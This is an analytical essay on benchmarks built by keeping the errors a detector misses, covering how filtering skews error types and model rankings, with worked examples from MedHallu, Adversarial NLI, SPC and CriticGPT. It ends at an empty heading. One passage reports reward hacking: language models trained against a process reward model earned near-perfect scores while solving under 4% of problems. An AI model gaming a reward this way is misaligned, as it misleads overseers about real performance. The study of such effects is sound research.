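Suppose a pool has 500 slips, such as a wrong digit, and 500 omissions, such as a missing warning. Detector A finds 95% of the slips and 60% of the omissions. It misses 25 slips and 200 omissions, so omissions make up half of the pool but 89% of the errors the filter keeps.

The table assumes that a checker's chance of finding an error depends only on the type.

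| Checker | Slips found | Omissions found | Rate on the pool | Rate on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on a retest | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 64% |
| Detector D | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 55% |
| Detector E | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Human rater | 50% | 40% | 45% | 41% |

D is 2.5 points ahead of E on the pool but 15 points behind on the kept set. D is very good at finding slips, but filtering with A removed nearly all of them from the kept set. E finds both types of error equally often, so the change in the mix of errors doesn't affect it.

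With two types of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the two checkers' gaps in detection rate between types. For A and D that is 0.35 × 0.45 / 4, or 0.039. Dividing by A's miss rate of 22.5% gives the 17.5-point drop in D's detection rate. The human rater's gap is 10 points, so the human detection rate drops by only four points. Discarding 775 of 1,000 candidates therefore makes the test barely harder for people.

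D also drops further than A does when A is retested, because D's gap between slips and omissions is wider. A large drop therefore doesn't prove that a model took part in the filtering.

Suppose instead that the filter has the opposite weakness and finds 60% of the slips and 95% of the omissions. It has the same overall detection rate as A, but it keeps 200 slips and 25 omissions. D finds 90% of these kept errors, a higher share than it finds in the pool, and leads E by 20 points.

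*EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual defects, such as a misstated formula, in correct solutions. Its rule-based checks flagged none of the conceptual defects, so a filter made of those checks would keep all 60. Four language models used as judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

A detector's weak spots can also depend on its prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed chains of reasoning, found that omissions were the hardest type of error for both people and models to detect. A model found 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt built around a list of error types, at the same false alarm rate of 20%. The prompt made little difference for contradictions and fabrications. A filter would therefore keep 69% of the omissions with the generic prompt but 21% with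 the detailed one, so two researchers who report using the same model as their filter could end up with very different sets of errors.

People don't always find the same tasks hard as models do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematics and language tasks and best on vision tasks, while models did the reverse. Across 19 subcategories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64. A filter that kept the models' failures on that exam would tend to favour the categories people find easier. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, so keeping the models' failures would be more likely to make the set harder for people. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

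### Stronger filters

Covariance is the correlation, r, between two checkers' successes multiplied by the standard deviation of each. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. The same algebra gives how much checker B's success rate drops after filtering.

```
drop = r × √[P(B) × (1 - P(B))] × √[P(A) / (1 - P(A))]
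```

The last factor grows with A's detection rate. The table shows its effect on a checker that finds 70% of the pool and has a correlation of 0.3 with the filter.

| Filter's detection rate | Last factor | B's rate on the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 56% |
| 80% | 2 | 43% |
| 90% | 3 | 29% |

So a stronger filter can make a set harder for other checkers even if its misses are no more closely related to theirs.

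Phang and colleagues ran probably still the broadest experiment on how difficulty depends on the detector, although their models are now several generations old. They filtered SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, and scored all 18 of their models on the examples that each model's filter kept.

Stronger filters lowered nearly every model's scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI, but none scored above 45% on the pairs kept by the strongest filter, where guessing would score 33%. On the common-sense tests, most models still scored well above chance even with the strongest filters.

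A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter keeps the examples on which those shortcuts fail, but a strong filter solves many of them and discards them.

The ranking of the models changed from filter to filter, most of all on SNLI and MNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may simply be close to guessing on the examples that remain. After the strongest filters, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on SNLI and MNLI, a range in which a few lucky answers can change the ranking. The best six models were also close before filtering, scoring between 89.6% and 90.8% on the full MNLI. Much of the change in ranking could therefore be noise.

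When models were tested on errors filtered by a copy of themselves, each ranked several places lower than on the full dataset, except the weakest, which was already last and stayed there. Noise can't explain this pattern. The filter and the tested model were trained separately from the same starting point, so the disadvantage extends to models closely related to the filter. It doesn't always lower a model's rank, since GPT-5 still ranked first in *FLAWS* on errors it had once missed.

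*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Justin Li, 2026) explains why, when a benchmark drops questions that enough models in a panel answer correctly, a model's own vote can lower its score but not raise it. Suppose four models vote, and a question stays if fewer than half of them get it right. One model's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. In that case, a wrong answer keeps the question and counts against the model, while a right answer removes the question, so the model gets no credit for it. The model therefore can't score higher on the questions kept with its own vote than on those kept with an outside model voting in its place, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

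On BigCodeBench, a coding test, the penalty also appeared when the panel's models answered in a different prompt format, even though those answers had never been used as votes. When one model family made up half the panel, models from that family outside the panel were also at a modest disadvantage.

Justin Li also checked whether the filter changed rankings on the questions MMLU-Pro retained from the older test MMLU. Some models swapped places more often on these questions than on comparison sets matched for subject and difficulty, but the excess was mainly among models scoring close to chance and descendants of Llama 2, the model family with half of the panel's votes. He couldn't establish a reversal among the filter models and the systems not derived from them. These effects are milder than those on SNLI and MNLI, and they suggest that rankings are most at risk among models that score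 near chance or are related to the filter models.

### MedHallu's three filter models

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores of filter models and outside models side by side. Its test has 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by Qwen2.5-14B. The three filter models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, tried to pick the more accurate answer. A false answer that fooled all three counts as hard, one that fooled two as medium and one that fooled only one as easy. If repeated attempts produced no false answer that passed the checks, the one closest to the correct answer went into the easy tier.

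Fourteen models, including these three, then judged single answers as true or false. Pandit and colleagues report F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, so a low value of either pulls it down. The table gives the scores of seven models that judged answers without supporting text, and the last column shows the difference between the two tiers.

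| Model | Part in building the set | F1, easy | F1, hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Filter | 0.783 | 0.446 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Filter | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Filter | 0.733 | 0.402 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewriter | 0.773 | 0.483 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.22 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | None | 0.600 | 0.264 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.11 |

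The three filter models drop by 0.34 on average, and the other 11 by 0.20. Selection on the filter models' mistakes would produce this gap. But Llama3-Med42-8B, a medical model not used in the filtering, drops as much as the filter models do. As with detector D, it may just have the same weaknesses.

The outside models also do worse on the hard tier, which shows that its errors aren't hard only for the panel. GPT-4o's score drops by 0.22, although it comes from the same company as GPT-4o mini and may share some of its blind spots.

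Pandit and colleagues repeated the test with each question's source passage included in the prompt. The filter models' drops shrank to between 0.15 and 0.16, about the same as for GPT-4o (0.14) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.16). The filter models had originally voted without seeing the passages, and most of the extra difficulty disappeared once they had them. The tiers therefore reflect how hard the errors are for these models when they work from memory.

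Pandit and colleagues remark that size doesn't guarantee skill, because Qwen2.5-3B had a higher overall F1 (0.606) than three larger models: Gemma 2 9B (0.515), Llama-3.1-8B (0.522) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.553). But Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B were used for the filtering, so the test consists largely of answers they had misjudged. On the easy tier, where selection against each filter model is weakest, Qwen2.5-3B scored below all three larger models. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-8B took no part in the filtering and still scored below Qwen2.5-3B overall.

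The rest probably comes from how F1 scores a model that flags most answers. Fewer than half of the answers Qwen2.5-3B flagged were false (a precision of 0.495). Its F1 and precision together imply that it flagged about 78% of the false answers. If the test contained equal numbers of true and false answers, it also flagged about 80% of the true ones, so it could hardly distinguish the two.

On such a test, a model that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than every model in the study except GPT-4o. Filtering also doesn't lower the detection rate of a checker that flags answers at random, because its flags are uncorrelated with any filter. A small drop in detection rate between tiers can therefore come from a lack of skill.

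### JudgerEva's two hard subsets

Li and colleagues' first hard subset, with 245 items, came from the mistakes of the judges they wanted to compare, so they built a second. They gave about 288 items to Gemini 2.5 Pro, without regard to how the judges had done on them. Gemini added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer, leaving the planted error in place. This worked for 139 items.

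| Error type | Full set | Chosen by judges' mistakes (245) | Built independently (139) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 25% | 62% | 28% |
| Logical reversal | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Overclaim | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| Omission | 25% | 16% | 22% |

The filter more than doubled the share of fabrications, mainly because weaker judges often missed them. An overall score on the 245 items therefore mostly measures how well a detector spots fabricated facts.

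The next table compares the judges' overall scores. The figures for the 245 items average the scores for each error type, weighted by number of items. Both columns count each pair of answers in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Chosen by judges' mistakes | Built independently |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 71% |
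| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 51% |

The best and worst judges differ by 57 points on the first subset and 25 on the second. GPT-4o-mini scores 29%, far below chance, since so many of the items were included only because it got them wrong.

However, GPT-4o-mini does have a weakness for fabrications. On the 39 fabrications in the independent subset, it chose correctly only 27% of the time, possibly because invented detail makes it more likely to choose the wrong option.

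The judges rank in broadly the same order on both subsets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and the same three judges last, in the same order. But Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from second on the first subset to fourth on the second. On omissions, Haiku leads Sonnet 70.5% to 59.2% on the first subset but trails 33.3% to 36.7% on the second, which has only 30 omissions.

In the independent subset, as in the full set, a judge that was strong overall could be weak on omissions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on omissions but ranked fifth and seventh overall. The correlation between overall accuracy and omission accuracy was -0.33. With seven judges, a correlation that weak could easily be chance, but it is enough to show that the overall ranking is a poor guide to the ranking on omissions.

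The second subset doesn't depend on the judges' mistakes, but it still isn't neutral. Five of the seven judges scored below 40% on its omissions, which is worse than guessing. After the rewriting, the "correct" answer has its own flaw and the answer with the omission has additional true content, so some judges may have had good reason to prefer it.

### How often models miss the same things

The overlap between detectors varies a lot between studies, partly because researchers measure it differently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

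Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes.

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)
```

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation r of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. These figures may overstate the models' mistakes, because a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most, and the majority choice of 100 annotators was treated as the right answer.

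Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. The 60% can't go directly into the covariance formula, which uses the rate at which two models fail on the same items.

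In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. By contrast, when *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models could check an AI agent's work against a list of requirements, the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

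Two judges' mistakes can have a low overlap and still be correlated. If overlap means the number of mistakes both judges make divided by the number made by at least one, two unrelated judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. If each were wrong 10% of the time, they would overlap by about 5%, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without the error rates.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 overlapped by 52% in the errors they found, while reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. Much of the variation between different models' findings therefore also occurs between two runs of one model.

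Replacing one of two Claude reviews with a review by another company's model still raised the share of errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer. The study is also small, and Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against raw model output.

Choosing a detector from another model family may only slightly reduce the overlap in missed errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two classifiers' errors was 0.36 when their models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type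 of classifier it rose slightly.

A change of that size matters somewhat more for a filter. Each classifier accepted roughly 22% of the false claims, and a filter would keep only those, so one percentage point of all the false claims is four or five points of the kept ones. But the differences between pairs of classifiers were much larger, with joint acceptance ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure the overlap than to infer it from the companies' names.

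### Held-out detectors

A held-out detector, one not used in the filtering, shows how much of the difficulty carries over to other models. In an early example, *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) tested social bias with sentences that at least one of three models had misjudged, and held out a fourth model, ALBERT.

ALBERT's accuracy was in the high 90s on the original test and 68.9% on the new one. The difficulty therefore transferred to a model outside the filter, although some of the drop may come from the rewriting that preceded filtering. ELECTRA, a filter model, scored 33.8%. RoBERTa, also a filter model, scored about the same as ALBERT, so being in the filter doesn't always visibly lower a model's score. The filter keeps any item that at least one of its models gets wrong, so a model that makes few of those mistakes loses little accuracy.

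To measure the transfer, the researcher needs the held-out detector's rate on the pool as well as on the kept set. A rate of 55% on the kept set could mean a drop of 17.5 points, as for detector D, or no drop. If running the detector on the whole pool is too expensive, a random sample is enough. The difference between the two rates, multiplied by A's miss rate, is an estimate of c.

Invalid items also lower this rate, as they do on a retest. If 25 invalid items were kept along with the 225 errors and E flagged none of the invalid items, its apparent rate would fall from 70% to 63%, which would make E appear to share some of A's blind spots.

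The held-out detector should also come from outside the filter's family, because Phang and colleagues and Justin Li found that filtering penalizes models related to the filter. A single held-out detector shows only its own overlap with the filter. In the worked example, testing with E alone would suggest that filtering had changed nothing, while testing with D alone would suggest that it had made the set much harder. Using several held-out detectors with different strengths gives a fuller measure of difficulty, especially if the researcher reports each error type separately.

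When every available model is also a candidate for testing, the researcher can leave out one model at a time and score it on the errors that the others missed. No model is then tested on errors chosen because it missed them. But each model gets a somewhat different set of errors, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Mixed panels

Phang and colleagues suggest combining varied models in the filter so that the whole penalty doesn't fall on a single model. In the worked example, the researcher could pair A with the filter that has the opposite weakness and keep only the errors both miss. If their misses within each type are independent, 10 slips and 10 omissions remain. D and E then score 72.5% and 70%, the same as on the pool, which restores their original order.

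However, the yield has fallen from 22.5% to 2%, and the set is no harder for D than the pool was. In this simplified example, all the added difficulty for D came from the surplus of omissions, which is now gone. A real pool also contains slips and omissions that are hard for most detectors, and a balanced panel would keep more of those.

A panel of detectors that share a weakness makes the imbalance worse. If three detectors like A missed errors independently within each type, about 32 omissions and almost no slips would get past all three. D would find 50% of that set. If omissions are hard for most models, as in *Critical or Compliant?*, adding more models to the panel may only increase the share of omissions in the set.

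The researcher can also correct the mix directly by filtering each type of error separately and keeping equal numbers of each. With 25 slips and 25 of the 200 omissions, D and E would again score 72.5% and 70% on average. This works only for differences the researcher has labelled. If A and D both struggle with long answers, keeping equal numbers of slips and omissions won't correct for that.

### How a kept set ages

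The kept set depends on what detectors could do when the researcher ran the filter. A later model that finds 98% of slips and 95% of omissions would find 95% of the 225 errors that A missed, so the ceiling problem would return.

A detector can also improve without its score on the kept set changing much. If a new version of D found 99% of slips instead of 95%, it would miss a fifth as many, but its rate on the kept set would rise only from 55.0% to 55.4% because the set has just 25 slips. Filtering with one detector left mostly omissions in the set, so it would remain mainly a test of omissions even if slips later became the more pressing problem.

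Filtering the same pool again with the better model would leave about 10 slips and 25 omissions. Those 35 errors would probably be hard for other strong models too, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make mistakes that are more alike. But a lower score on the new set wouldn't mean that checkers had got worse. Invalid items also make up more of what the filter keeps as it improves.

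Researchers need a fixed reference to compare results across years. They can use the unfiltered pool if they save it with the detector's exact version, prompt and settings. They can then run old and new detectors on the same random sample of the pool and work out how much of a change in scores came from the checkers and how much from the filter.

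## Rewriting until the detector misses, and retraining the detector

A filter discards an error that the detector catches. The researcher can instead send it back to the rewriter until the detector misses it. This produces far more errors from the same correct answers, but it also gives the rewriter several chances to find what that particular detector misses.

If a detector catches the shared list in `n_lists` by recognising the multiplication after `[[]]`, a rewriter given this information can plant the same error in another form.

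```python
def n_lists(n):
    inner = []
    return [inner for _ in range(n)]
```

This looks much more like the correct version, but all n entries still refer to the same list. A detector that relies on the multiplication will now miss the error, though a checker can find it as easily as before by tracing where each list comes from.

The same thing can happen across a whole pool. Detector A from the earlier example finds 95% of slips and 60% of omissions, and detector D finds 95% and 50%. The table shows what a researcher gets from 1,000 correct answers if the rewriter produces slips and omissions equally often. In the last row, the rewriter responds to feedback by writing an omission after every failed attempt.

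| Procedure | Answers that yield a missed error | Omissions among those errors | D's detection rate on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.5% | 89% | 55% |
| Up to five attempts without feedback | 72% | 89% | 55% |
| Up to five attempts with feedback | 90% | 97% | 51% |

Retrying without feedback has the same effect as filtering a larger pool, so the mix of errors stays the same. Feedback raises the yield further by steering the rewriter towards the kind of error A tends to miss, and the slips almost disappear.

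Some of the extra yield can also be luck. If the rewriter changes only the wording, and the detector still has an 80% chance of finding the error in each version, the detector will miss at least one of five versions 67% of the time, even though the missed versions are no harder than the others.

An extreme case of fitting to one detector involves process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to maximise the scores of a fixed process reward model. The language models earned near-perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

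### MedHallu's revision loop

Pandit and colleagues used a revision loop to write the false medical answers in MedHallu.

1. **Draft.** The rewriter produces a false answer within 10% of the correct answer's length. It chooses one of four types of error.
2. **Panel.** The three filter models compare the false answer with the correct one.
3. **Meaning check.** Another model checks whether each answer entails the other. If both directions score at least 0.75, the draft counts as a paraphrase and fails.
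4. **Success.** The loop stops if the draft passes the meaning check and fools at least one panel model.
5. **Feedback.** If the draft fails, GPT-4o mini analyses what gave it away, such as phrases that sound artificial, and the rewriter uses this criticism to revise it. The software for this step is TextGrad, which improves a text by feeding a model's criticism into the next version.
6. **New attempt.** If the revision fails too, the rewriter starts afresh, for up to five attempts.
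7. **Fallback.** If nothing has passed by then, the program takes the candidate most similar to the correct answer and labels it easy.

The paper also states a stricter rule, that a draft must fool a majority of the panel. But its easy tier is for answers that fooled only one model, which fits the looser rule.

GPT-4o mini gives the feedback and is also on the panel, so the rewriter gets advice from one of the models it has to fool. The advice is mostly about style, which may limit its value. In a separate analysis, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Answers in the same group tended to either all fool the detector or all fail. A rewriter would therefore probably gain more from changing what a failed answer claims than from changing how it is worded.

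Each stop condition affects the final mix of easy and hard items. The loop ends as soon as any model misses the error, so an answer that gets past only one model goes into the easy tier even if another revision would have gotten past all three. Requiring all three models to miss the error would produce more hard items, but more questions would run out of attempts, and the errors would fit the models' shared weaknesses more closely.

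Stopping early also means the loop accepts an easier type of error whenever the detector misses it, even if another type would be harder to detect. In 76% of MedHallu's items, the false answer misreads the question. A Qwen model judged about 69% of these correctly, compared with 54% of the answers that left out essential information.

The limit of five attempts determines how many questions need the fallback. The fallback keeps questions for which the panel caught every draft, which a plain filter would drop. This preserves the range of questions but adds answers that may not have fooled any member of the panel.

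The fallback can also let in invalid items. A draft may have failed because it meant the same as the correct answer, and such a paraphrase is likely to be the most similar candidate. Choosing only among drafts that passed the meaning check would reduce this risk.

How similar a wrong answer is to the correct one is only weakly related to how hard it is to detect. Groups of answers that fooled the detector had an average similarity of 0.715 to the correct answer, out of a maximum of 1, and the other groups averaged 0.696.

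### Retraining between rounds

A revision loop leaves the detector unchanged, but a researcher can also retrain it on the errors it missed, then collect a new set that the improved detector misses. The best-known early example is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. People wrote the items, but the procedure would work much the same way with a language model as the rewriter.

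Each worker received a passage and had to write a statement to fit an assigned label, which was that the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. The worker saw the model's response to each statement and kept trying until the model got one wrong or the tries ran out. The limit was five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each apparent success, and a third broke any ties.

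After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the collected items and older data, then started again with new passages. The training data included items the model had judged correctly, but the test sets contained only its confirmed mistakes. In rounds 2 and 3, workers faced a model drawn at random from several versions, so they couldn't exploit the quirks of just one.

| Round | Model | Items the model seemed to get wrong | Confirmed mistakes | Share confirmed | Average tries |
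|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 |

The later models were harder to fool, and a smaller share of their apparent mistakes were real, as the formula for invalid items predicts. The workers' extra tries may also have led to more contrived statements. A researcher who retrains a detector without checking the labels would therefore train it on a larger share of wrong labels in each round.

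### Training on what a model got wrong

Evidence on whether such training helps with ordinary material is mixed. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, others for each that fooled another model, ELECTRA, and a third group wrote questions with no model involved. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from different groups.

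Training on the questions that had fooled BERT usually helped on test sets that other researchers had built to fool models. On three of them, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than it did after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 other question sets, most of them not designed to fool a model, training on ordinary questions usually worked better, and for BERT the advantage was significant on nine. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

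Training BERT only on the questions it had failed made its results worse. It scored 30.3% on the biomedical set when trained instead on a random selection of all the questions written to fool it, including those it had answered correctly. This may be because the failures covered a narrower range. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT.

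That experiment ran a single round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argue that a few rounds fix only some types of error, but that many rounds together can cover most of what a task requires. They ran 20 rounds of the Adversarial NLI task on a small set of passages. Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on ordinary examples.

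The number of rounds may explain the different results, but the studies also differ in their tasks and tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested on a dozen existing datasets from many sources, while Wallace and colleagues used one test set made for their study. When training a critic, it is safer to include a random sample of the candidate pool along with the errors the critic missed. In the question-answering experiment, adding the adversarial questions to existing training data removed some of the losses.

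### Training the rewriter and the critic together

Recent systems train the rewriter as well as the critic. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to replace a correct step in a mathematical solution with a subtly wrong one, and a second copy to judge whether a step was correct.

To verify an error, SPC has a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This needs no human labels, but it measures whether the altered step prevents a right answer, not whether the step is false. A true but confusing step could count as an error, and a false step that the third model notices and corrects would not.

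*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a similar system, APRM, built from two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A program compares each altered step with the dataset's correct step. It requires the two to be similar in length and wording, then checks for differences in the algebra or numbers, illegal operations and inconsistent units. This comparison could wrongly flag a true statement as an error because it differs from another true statement. For example, "the chance of an odd number is 1/3" and "the chance of an even number is 2/3" can both be true of the same die.

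The critic in each system gains a point for a correct judgment and loses one for a wrong judgment. It trains on both correct and altered steps. The rewriters' rewards differ slightly between the systems.

| Result of the rewrite | SPC rewriter | APRM rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Real error that the critic misses | +1 | +1 |
| Real error that the critic finds | -1 | 0 |
| No real error | -1 | -1 |

APRM's rule ranks an obvious error above a harmless edit, so training favours real errors even when the rewriter can't yet fool the critic. SPC penalises both equally, but its training still depends on the penalty for invalid edits. The share of the rewriter's steps that passed the validity check rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds. When Chen and colleagues left failed edits out of the training examples, the share fell to 12.1%.

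APRM's errors became subtler during training. One problem involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, depending on whether the result is odd or even. Early on, the rewriter miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chance of a 2 correctly for each case, then averaged the two with equal weight. That gives 1/4, but even results are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9.

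Chen and colleagues tested whether SPC's critic had improved on naturally occurring errors, using solutions that language models had written and people had labelled step by step. On ProcessBench, one of these tests, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The results for two others give detection and false alarms separately.

| Test | Training | Wrong steps found | Correct steps rejected |
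|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% |
| PRM800K | After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| DeltaBench | Before the game | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 52.8% | 31.8% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which uses much longer chains of reasoning than the critic saw in training, the critic's average score rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but it found fewer of the real errors than it did before training. Someone who wants a critic to catch rare, serious mistakes might prefer the untrained version there.

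Like *SPC*, *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) addresses false alarms. One critic invents errors in a correct solution, and the model that wrote the solution earns a reward for leaving it unchanged.

Juneja and colleagues mainly tested APRM by using it to guide other models through mathematics problems. They report that accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher with APRM than with the strongest comparable reward model, but averaging their published scores across five tests and four problem-solving models gives about 2.3 points. These models made their own mistakes, so the result is indirect evidence that APRM learned to recognise natural errors. APRM also had the highest accuracy, precision and recall of the methods compared on a sample of human-labelled steps from PRM800K.

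However, a critic trained this way may not learn to detect errors that its rewriter can't produce. APRM repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. One solution used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms didn't alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the rewriter was too weak to write such errors. Using a larger model as the rewriter improved results more than using a larger critic.

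### Comparing scores across rounds

When each round selects errors that the current detector misses, that detector will score badly on the new set however much it has improved. The accuracy figures from *Adversarial NLI* show how misleading such low scores can be. Guessing would score 33% on each round's test, and MNLI is an ordinary test of the same skill.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MNLI |
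|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, used in round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, used in round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, used in round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

The RoBERTa model used in round 2 scored 19.3% on that round's test, and the round 3 model, which had more training, scored 44.3% on the same test. Each model scored about 20% on its own round's test, so those scores don't show the improvement. Some of the rise from 19.3% to 44.3% was inevitable, because the round 2 items were chosen for fooling the round 2 model. A similar RoBERTa model with less training, which played no part in collecting the items, scored 24.2% on them. So selection probably accounts for about five points of the rise, and training for most of the rest. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

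The content of the tests changed too. Questions about numbers and quantities made up 38% of the round 1 items that Nie and colleagues examined, but less than 20% in round 3, which also drew on news, fiction and other new sources. Differences in results between rounds therefore reflect changes in the model, the errors and the subject matter together. The same problem arises when researchers switch critics while collecting data, as in the CriticGPT study.

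When the rewriter and the detector are both being trained, the rewriter's success rate can fall even as it improves, so researchers have to hold one side fixed to measure the other's progress. In SPC, one round of training improved both the rewriter and its critic, but the critic improved more. Before that round, the critic missed 20.6% of the rewriter's valid errors. The trained rewriter succeeded 32.5% of the time against the original critic, but only 13.2% of the time against the trained one.

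That imbalance affected the next round of training. When Chen and colleagues used the new rewriter against the new critic to generate training data, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using the new rewriter against the old critic raised it to 77.7%. Without a fixed outside test, they could easily have attributed the critic's decline to harder errors.

A critic can also lose its ability to find old errors as it learns to find new ones. To prevent this, half of APRM's training examples are errors from current and past versions of the rewriter. A researcher can check whether this works by keeping some of each round's errors out of all training and testing each new critic on every set held out so far.

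## What filtered errors show about human raters

OpenAI's CriticGPT study is probably the best-documented test of human raters on filtered errors, although people, not a language model, planted the errors. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know how often a reviewer would catch a bug that another contractor had planted in ChatGPT's code.

The contractor who planted a bug also ran a critic on the altered code to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. If the bug was too easy to find, the contractor tried a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule. They also changed the critic twice, so contractors aimed many bugs at ChatGPT and many others at an early version of CriticGPT. Even so, the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the research team.

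The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. Other contractors then judged whether each review identified the planted bug, using the description written when the bug was inserted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the review.

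CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and attributed most of the gap to three things. The most important was that people made fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

A review with more claims was more likely to include the planted bug, and the models' reviews contained many more invented problems and trivial complaints. Part of the gap therefore reflects how readily each side reported problems rather than how well it understood the code. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models, but they consider these reviewers representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI was using.

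### Planted bugs and bugs that a rater had already caught

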